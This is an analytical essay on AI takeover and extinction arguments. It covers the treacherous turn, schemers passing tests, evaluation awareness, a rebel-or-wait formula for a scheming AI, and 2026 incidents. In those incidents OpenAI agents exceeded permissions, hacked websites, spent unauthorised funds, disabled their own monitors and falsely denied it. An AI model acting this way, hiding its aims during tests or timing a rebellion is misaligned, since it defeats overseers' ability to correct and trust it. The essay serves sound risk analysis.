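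The main reply to the argument from chaos is that a sensible agent chooses plans that do not depend on predicting chaotic things. Heninger observes that professional pinball players already do this. They avoid the disks, catch the ball on a flipper, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post similarly argues that an AI asked for advice could propose plans that work whatever the weather.

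*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that an agent can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings unpredictably, but shaking it fast enough keeps it upright. The essay also argues that chaotic systems are everywhere, so if chaos made long-range planning impossible, people could not plan either. Chaos would limit an AI to human ability only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and there is no good reason to believe that. AI Impacts partly agrees. It doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrower AI helpers could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

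An agent that steers a chaotic system also has to keep steering it. People can influence the weather slightly by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust what they did every day as new errors grew. An AI manipulating a stock market or a crowd would likewise have to keep watching and correcting, and would lose its influence if somebody cut its connection. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that an AI must start and then leave alone, but a much smaller one if the AI can stay involved.

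### Time, labour and electricity

However fast an AI thinks, cells still take time to grow, and chip factories take years to build. Suppose people take ten years to develop a new machine, spending nine thinking and one waiting for experiments to finish and parts to arrive. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster, as MIRI imagines, would do the thinking in about eight hours but still wait a year. It would finish the project only about ten times faster than people.

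More generally, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times faster. However large k is, the result can't exceed 1/w:

| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 909 times |

An AI could try to shorten the wait for experimental results by running many experiments at once, learning more from each one, and using computer simulations where people understand the underlying rules well enough to trust the results. But some experiments can't begin until earlier ones finish, and simulations are least reliable where important facts are still unknown.

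The AI could also choose a plan that needs no new technology and hardly any laboratory work, such as stealing money or persuading officials. The time limit is therefore least useful against the crimes that Sable commits early in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and most useful against the kind of attack they expect, which uses strange technology that nobody knew was possible.

An AI also needs a lot of electricity. If each of the 200,000 chips that Galvanic uses for Sable's overnight run needed a kilowatt, including cooling, together they would draw about 200 megawatts, enough for more than 150,000 American homes. People supply the fuel, repair the power lines and replace broken chips, so the machines would soon stop if everyone died tomorrow.

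An AI that needs human labour could wait until robots can do the work, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, or it could rule the people who do the work now, much as an occupying army usually relies on local staff to run the power stations. Dependence on human labour gives an AI a reason to keep workers alive, but not to leave them in charge, so it protects people better against extinction than against takeover.

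People could try to stop the AI by cutting off its electricity. That would be easy while it ran in one building. Once it had spread, they might have to shut off power across whole regions, which would put human lives at risk, as Gruetzemacher describes.

### Social friction

The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks stories of AI conquest often confuse intelligence with power. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), Walsh discusses a superintelligence that sets out to turn the planet into paperclips, an example Bostrom made famous. It would need planning permission for its factories, and if it got that, it would face a public outcry, court cases brought by interest groups, and activists blocking the bulldozers. Walsh compares this resistance to the growing opposition to data centres.

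This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that an AI could do something simply because it had worked out how. Very intelligent people often fail to get their way. But protesters can only object to a plan they know about, and a court order only matters if somebody can enforce it. Sable steals money without asking anyone's permission. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments want the robot factories because each fears falling behind the other.

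Friction would also slow people's response. A government that tried to shut down a dangerous but profitable AI might face lawsuits from its owner and complaints from its customers, while officials argued about whether the danger was real.

Friction also depends on people. A planning officer can refuse permission and a soldier can refuse an order, but only while humans hold those jobs. If AI gradually took them over, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the friction Walsh relies on would disappear before anyone tried to build a paperclip factory.

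### Chess with missing pieces

At the start of a conflict with AI, people would own almost everything, so it matters how far skill can make up for weak forces. Chess is a convenient way to study this, because the stronger player can start without some of their pieces, which is called playing at *odds*.

titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports an early result that seemed reassuring. titotal, an amateur, lost only one of ten games against the chess engine Stockfish, which started without its queen. titotal avoided bad blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the traditional count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a knight or bishop 3, titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would make the count 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 per cent, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

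But Stockfish isn't designed for games like this. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* explains that Stockfish picks its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it passes up attacks that would work only against a fallible one. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can exploit you if you choose at random, but you also can't profit from an opponent who plays rock too often.

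Several people have built versions of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, that do exploit human mistakes. These versions use the program's engine and networks but are developed independently of the main project. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on two home computers. They play far better with missing pieces than Stockfish did against titotal, and they have beaten some of the best players in the world. Kaufman reports the results in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), both from Leela Chess Zero, and in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post about the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura.

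| What Leela gave up | Speed | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes each | 17 players, the best an international master | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Two knights | 90 minutes each | Mostly weaker players | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
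| A queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall in the queen-for-knight challenge, which offered $300 to the first strong player to do so. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. Leela played these games with a network that its makers had trained for games without a rook.

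The results depend heavily on how much time the human has. Playing blitz without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909, but this fell to about 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes each. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can normally expect to score about 3 points in 100 games. Leela still played at blitz speed in the slow games, often against many people at once, so more time or a faster computer would presumably close part of the gap. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would have an even chance against Leela without a rook.

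Even with plenty of time, people found it hard to keep their advantage. Lichess scores how accurately each player moves, and in the slow games no one who scored below 97 per cent beat Leela when it played without a rook. Some players scored over 90 per cent and lost. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something.

These games suggest that skill can make up for a large material disadvantage if the opponents are fallible and in a hurry. But a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however well they play. An AI on one isolated computer might be in a similar position, while an AI that already ran factories and advised generals would have most of its pieces. People would benefit from extra time and from simplifying the situation, much as titotal did by exchanging pieces. They might, for instance, disconnect important systems from each other.

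Leela also had the advantage of practice, which a conquering AI might lack. Its makers trained it against a model of strong human players, and the odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. An AI couldn't practise taking over the world a million times, though it could learn a lot about people from its training and from ordinary conversations.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go systems

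In the board game Go, a weak player has repeatedly beaten a much stronger one without any material advantage. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, purely to find KataGo's mistakes. It beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 per cent of games.

The adversary does not play Go well in general. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until the adversary captures it, and KataGo loses the game. The adversary could still win when KataGo searched longer, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

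People can easily learn to defend against the attack, so a superhuman program ought to be able to learn it too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training | A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move |
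| The researchers ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | A new adversary won 81% of games at a lower search setting, after using less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender |
| The researchers built a Go program around a different kind of neural network | It lost to the same type of attack |

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced, but failed when the ring's shape or size changed in ways people would hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues also found an adversary that won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version in a new way, by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. They suspect that the weakness comes from *self-play*, in which a program learns mainly from games against itself and so never meets an opponent that plays differently.

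This is the best evidence that an AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can use. But finding the weakness required access to a frozen copy of KataGo, which the adversary could play without limit and which didn't learn from its defeats. Developers can similarly test copies of a new AI for blind spots before they release it. People already fighting an escaped AI might have no copy to practise on, and the AI might learn from every attempt.

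An AI could also look for blind spots in people. Leela's odds versions beat grandmasters in roughly the way the adversary beats KataGo, and in both cases the winner trained against its opponent or a model of it. A weakness in the AI helps people only if they can steer the conflict towards it, as with Stockfish's fortresses.

### RAND's study of extinction

Stix and colleagues suggested that detailed extinction scenarios might be scarce because there are few ways to kill everyone. A three-person RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined this in 2025, and he describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not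 whether it would try.

They considered three threats that people already worry about:

| Threat | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | Even the world's 12,000 or more warheads and the winter after them would leave survivors |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly through much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors |

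Human extinction would be very hard to cause. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 4,000, an AI would have to kill 199 out of every 200 of them.

The team also identified four things an AI would need:

1. It would have to adopt the aim of causing extinction.
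2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because survivors would remain after society collapsed.

Vermeer says an AI without all four capabilities would fail. A news report on the study, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), describes extinction by the AI of the time as unlikely. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, which makes the results less comforting than the hypothesis. Two of the three threats could plausibly kill everyone, though Vermeer thinks this would be immensely hard.

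The least convincing requirement is that an AI must aim to cause extinction. Vermeer notes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of an attack with weapons. But the route to extinction that Greenblatt considers most likely is industrial expansion. For that, an AI would need machines and independence from human workers, but no wish to kill anybody.

### The Observatory's reply and the bombing of Rotterdam

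The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, criticised RAND's team in a published reply for giving no reason why a future AI would restrict itself to the three threats they examined. It argued that the team had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

The Observatory also argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in this way could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

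The Observatory's arithmetic is correct. Dividing 1,150 by 9 million gives about 0.013 per cent, or one person in every 7,800, and the same share of today's world population would be about a million people. But the bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died, and including them raises the figure to nearly 0.04 per cent. That is still a tiny share, so the correction does not weaken the argument much.

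More seriously, the comparison takes for granted two advantages that Germany had. Germany already had bombers overhead and troops in the country, while an AI would first have to obtain something equivalent. It also faced a commander who could order nearly the whole Dutch army to stop fighting. Nobody can surrender on behalf of humanity, so an AI might have to defeat or deceive many governments separately. Even the Dutch surrender was incomplete, because the government escaped to London and continued the war from there.

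The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's main point. Being in control allowed the occupiers to murder more than 100,000 Dutch Jews over the next five years, far more people than had died in the invasion. The number of people an attacker has to kill to win is a poor guide to how many it can kill afterwards. Whether an AI would want to kill people is a separate question, and some of the possible reasons for it to spare them would still apply.

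### What a list of known methods can show

A list of methods can show that something is possible if one of them works. RAND's study partly does this for extinction, by finding two threats that might kill everyone. To show that extinction or takeover is impossible, a list would have to include every method, which nobody can do in a rich domain.

Ruling out known methods can still be good evidence, but how much it should reassure someone depends on what they thought beforehand. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a powerful AI could win by a method already on the list, and a 30 per cent chance that it could win by one nobody has thought of. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one would work is 51 per cent. A perfect study that ruled out everything on the list would lower this to 30 per cent, and no further work on those methods could reduce it. For a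 person who gave known methods the same 30 per cent chance but unknown methods only 2 per cent, the study would lower the total from about 31 per cent to 2 per cent.

Listing what an AI would need can be more useful than trying to predict its methods, because some needs are the same even for methods nobody has thought of. To keep running without people, any AI would need electricity, replacement chips and machines to do the repairs. We can measure how much of the work of supplying and maintaining these still requires human labor without knowing what the AI would do once it no longer needed that labor.

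## Why the danger might be noticed only when it is too late

People can cut off an AI's electricity only if they know in time that they need to. They might act too late for three different reasons. They could see what was happening but misunderstand it, as the intelligence agencies do in the story of Sable when they blame human hackers for the AI's attacks. The AI could hide its aims, leaving them little to see. Or they could understand the danger and still act too slowly.

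Each problem needs its own remedy. Better investigators would misread fewer attacks, at least when the AI used methods people could recognise, but they would find nothing wrong with an AI that behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning. Tools for examining an AI's internal workings might expose its aims, but they would not speed up a government that needed two years to pass a law.

### The treacherous turn

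The best-known account of how an AI could conceal its aims comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* tells it as a story, which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and armies put AI in charge of trucks, robots and drones. Some of these systems kill people because they misjudge a situation.
2. Smarter systems have fewer accidents. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and they have good data to support this.
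3. Researchers build a much more general AI and test it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. It cooperates, and its behaviour improves as they make it smarter.
4. The AI works out that its makers would shut it down or change it if it showed what it wanted. Cooperating is now the best way to advance its goal, whatever that goal is.
5. The test results are excellent, so the researchers release it.
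6. The AI grows stronger until nobody could stop it. It no longer gains anything by cooperating, and starts to pursue its goal directly.

Bostrom calls this change from cooperative to hostile behaviour the *treacherous turn*. The researchers in the story aren't especially careless. Their rule that smarter systems are safer has held for every system they have seen. It stops being reliable at step 4, but the test results look as good as before.

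*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, distinguishes an AI's ability to resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals from its ability to take what it wants by force. An AI with only the first ability could refuse correction, but would give itself away by refusing.

An AI could also turn on people without having planned to deceive them. Bostrom imagines one with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it knows no better way. Once it is clever enough, it realises that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Even a perfect lie detector would have given no warning before then, because the AI had no such plan. In another variation, an AI expects its makers to replace it with a different AI that has the same goal.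 It might deliberately malfunction so that they draw a false lesson and trust the replacement more.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI is a schemer, meaning that it wants power but is waiting until it can win. An honest AI would pass every test. The developer runs 300 tests, and the AI passes them all. What the developer should think now depends on how often a schemer would slip:

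| Chance that a schemer slips in any one test | Chance that a schemer passes all 300 | Chance that this AI is a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 7.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.5% |

If a schemer never slips, the developer learns nothing from 300 tests. A weak AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table because it lies badly and makes mistakes, so its clean record is good evidence about its aims. But a stronger AI may slip less often, and its further training could have changed its aims. The calculation also treats each test as independent. A schemer that saw through one test would probably see through similar ones, so 300 real tests would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

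Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that one could doubt anybody in this way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They are right about the co-worker, because poisoners are so rare that the estimated chance of meeting one starts at almost zero, and the cookies are no reason to raise it. Good behaviour that a scheming AI would imitate is also no reason to change the estimated chance that an AI is scheming, so the disagreement is about whether to start at 10 per cent or close to zero. Barnett and colleagues would start close to zero, because millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody.

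### The point of no return

People can also lose their chance to act before there is any visible harm. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, defines the *point of no return* as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this could come years before an AI holds political power, and gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still in its box, but nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them not to.
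- Fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing down or keeping them out of powerful positions.
- AI is good at persuasion but not much else. Factions have used it to make public debate so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously.

Nobody has died in any of these examples, and in the first one the AI hasn't left its box. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* has the same gap, with more than two years between the committee's vote and the killing.

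Kokotajlo accepts that influence might instead disappear gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Each year of delay would then make the job harder but not impossible, and people waiting for a clear signal that time was running out might never get one.

### Whether weaker AIs would give themselves away

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who all work at Mechanize, think that people would get plenty of warning. They argue that a wide range of power lies between an agent with none and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off, but it can't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the same range. Those strong enough to resist control in some situations but too weak to win will misbehave where people can see it, and developers will correct them.

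Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing those. Barnett and colleagues say this has worked for AI too, because OpenAI used the same process to make its models much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They compare AI to a programme of genetic engineering that made people smarter over many generations. The last generation could easily defeat everybody else, but society would have had a long time to notice anything going wrong.

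Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. They divide AI development into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried (quoted by Barnett and colleagues). Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period but need them to work in the second. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a spacecraft that has to survive near Mars after being tested only on Earth.

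Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between an AI that people can safely study and one that could defeat them. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. He also expects visible disruption before then, such as job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism, which could alarm the public enough to lead to stricter rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks assessing a claim that broad would take a whole book.

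The objection is strong if an AI's behaviour changes as smoothly as its abilities. But a scheming AI's abilities could grow a little each month while its behaviour changed all at once, when it judged that it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about enslaved dragons that roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons would behave, because dragons don't exist. That is a fair criticism of the story, but it doesn't show that a slowly improving AI would reveal its aims early.

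Whether it would depends partly on how cautious it was. Suppose an AI that rebels now has a chance p of winning. If it waits, there is a chance s that nobody replaces or retrains it in the meantime, and it would then have a chance q of winning. If it cares only about winning, it should rebel now when

p > s × q.

Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of taking control later, provided it survives until then. If its chance of surviving is 95 per cent, it should wait until its chance of succeeding now reaches about 86 per cent. If it expects its makers to replace it soon, and its chance of surviving is only 10 per cent, it should try as soon as its chance of succeeding now passes 9 per cent. About nine in ten rebellions at that level would fail, and people would learn a great deal from them.

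Developers replace their models often, which supports Barnett's argument because it could give an AI reason to act before it is replaced. Recklessness also supports his argument, since an AI that overestimated its chances of success would reveal itself early. But an AI might not mind being replaced if it expected its successor to have the same goal, as in Bostrom's variation, and it would then have little reason to hurry.

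The other assumption is that AI would advance too quickly for people to correct problems in time. If AI took two years to go from causing noticeable trouble to being able to take control, and people needed six months to find and fix each problem, they could fix about four. If it took three months, they wouldn't finish fixing the first. MIRI expects the change to be fast. It points out that Go programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days.

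A Go program can improve at those speeds partly because it can play millions of games without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world. Language models have improved more gradually, which fits the continuum argument better, though MIRI expects this to change once AI can improve itself. Barnett and colleagues' argument requires progress to stay slow enough for people to respond, and at least some weaker AIs to be incautious. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only one of these conditions to fail. If progress were very fast, people would have no time to correct even AIs that misbehaved openly. Slow progress would not help if AIs schemed patiently, because people would see nothing to correct.

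### Whether models know when people are testing them

If a schemer could tell when it was being tested, it could behave well only during tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Haiku 4.5, a document that describes how the company tested the model. Testers gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame somebody for financial crimes, and in all three kinds of scenario it often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic decided not to publish the full results because it wasn't confident that they showed what the model would do in a real situation.

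A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. The model also made about 30 per cent more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of that increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

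In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. This awareness had so far had a modest effect on its behaviour. Anthropic also found significant rates of awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, which the model did not always put into words.

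These figures don't all measure the same thing, so they can't show a precise trend. Some of the awareness is also harmless. Mythos Preview made its clearest remarks mainly in extreme scenarios, such as when testers told it that a misaligned AI had stolen it, which would make a sensible person suspicious too.

The main problem with an AI recognising tests is that developers learn less from them. In the earlier example, a schemer slipped up in 1 test out of 100. Suppose it recognised 29 per cent of the 300 tests and never slipped up in those. If it also passed the other 213, the developer's estimate of the chance that it was scheming would still fall from 10 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests, the estimate would fall only to 7.6 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point more cautiously, warning that the absence of observed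 failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that prompted Amodei's warning is the best-documented case of people missing warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system not intended for messages, and that on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later ran the security response did not know how much these behaviours mattered.

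On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the security team repaired the shared system after an outage, incidentally erasing the board. The agents had rebuilt it by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first note.

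The agents concealed very little during those weeks. They wrote down their reasoning and left messages for one another in a system that OpenAI ran. The company had the evidence but misunderstood it, so the treacherous turn doesn't describe well what went wrong. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

Other warnings came to light even later. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months afterwards. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. The agent considered whether this was allowed and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose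 not to publish another case, in which agents took over a German wiki, because it resembled cases the company had already shared.

The breach of an Australian government website shows how long it can take to detect and report an AI's actions. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency responsible for the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

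The delay angered the government, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. But news of the breach took three months to reach the prime minister's office, even though no AI was trying to delay it.

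In response, OpenAI paused some work, delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. But in October it reported two cases in which agents had weakened that kind of monitoring during ordinary programming jobs. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off security alerts on 3 October after somebody had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later another agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, deleted its own monitor during a job that involved copying code between projects, then denied this when it reported to the programmer.

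Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation. It hasn't ruled out that its models have some tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial is the most worrying detail, though an agent might deny something because it lost track of what it had done, to look successful, or to stay unmonitored. Only the last would be a step towards a treacherous turn.

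Barnett and colleagues could fairly point out that OpenAI published the October cases within about two and a half weeks, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare breach. They could also cite an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures while only some of its staff were using the model, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators connected the company's own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

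The blogger Zvi praises OpenAI for pausing and for explaining why, but worries that people have become numb to such reports, now expecting models to be misaligned and responding only when the misalignment gets in the way of a product they want to release. Their repairs might then remove the visible misbehaviour and leave its cause in place. But in September Anthropic did raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

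None of the published cases shows an AI trying to take over. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack mainly to cheating and to agents that would not give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking because they had misread how the test was scored. This gained them no extra marks. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which provides an ordinary explanation for their behaviour.

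Some of the agents began to collect passwords and access for the group even when these didn't help with their own tasks. This is a small but real example of instrumental convergence. But the agents collected the passwords to pass a test, and showed no sign of seeking power over people after it ended.

OpenAI caught these agents because they were clumsy or open about what they were doing. An AI with a hidden long-term plan would try to avoid both mistakes, so nobody can tell from the 19 cases whether any careful schemers exist, or roughly how many.

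## Whether a claim that names no method can be tested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

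Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's post names no method. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon warned of AI that would soon be able to hack into anything, transform any field overnight and gain "real power and resources". This list of abilities doesn't specify how anyone would die.

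Toby Walsh responded two weeks later in Information Age with five scenarios for human extinction. Walsh orders them from vaguest to most precise, and thinks this is also roughly the order from least to most probable. The vaguest is "We'll never know", which Walsh calls an annoying catch-22 because we would have to be superintelligent to predict what a superintelligence could do.

### Two objections that cover every answer

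When somebody asks how AI would kill us, one can name a method or decline to, and critics have an objection to each.

If the answer names a method, skeptics can explain why it would fail. In response to a bioweapon scenario, the third he considers, Walsh argues that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. Kraus finds ways to block many of the steps in the story of Sable. Researchers could be alarmed by an AI that thinks in a language they can't read, companies could guard its weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the Sable story the best attempt so far but finds it weak and unconvincing. RAND's team, writing in Scientific American, examined three named threats and judged extinction very hard to cause, though not impossible.

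Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, has a different objection to named methods, which starts from a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance of a dangerous event, the exposure is what people stand to lose, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall argues that if the method is an engineered virus, the hazard is the virus. Virologists can study how dangerous it would be, and governments should spend more on public health no matter who might design it. If such a virus is possible, people would probably invent it without AI, but later. Once other sciences cover all the named methods, the remaining fear is that AI will do something people could never do, or something nobody has mentioned, and nobody can estimate how vulnerable people are to that.

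Benthall is right that better public health would be worth having. But unlike a virus that escapes from a laboratory, an AI that wanted power might respond to a vaccine by switching to a cyberattack. Experts who each study one hazard could miss the danger from an agent that chooses between them.

Critics say the claim that AI would harm people is empty if it names no method. The forum post *On thinking about AI risks concretely* complains that people who warn about AI avoid saying how it would kill anyone. It says their arguments show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but don't tell anyone what to do about it.

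Each objection can be fair, but together they would dismiss a true warning as easily as a false one. Suppose an adviser in Tenochtitlán had warned in 1519 that Cortés might take the city. If the adviser had predicted a kidnapping, the emperor could have doubled his guard and stopped worrying. If the adviser had said only that the strangers were dangerous, the emperor could have asked what they would do. He could have responded in the same two ways if the strangers had been harmless.

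### Likely outcomes and unlikely stories

Adding details to a story makes it less likely to be true. Every takeover by engineered disease is a takeover, so "an AI takes over" must be at least as likely as "an AI takes over with a disease". If a story has five details, and each has an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance of being right. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely because it is easier to picture.

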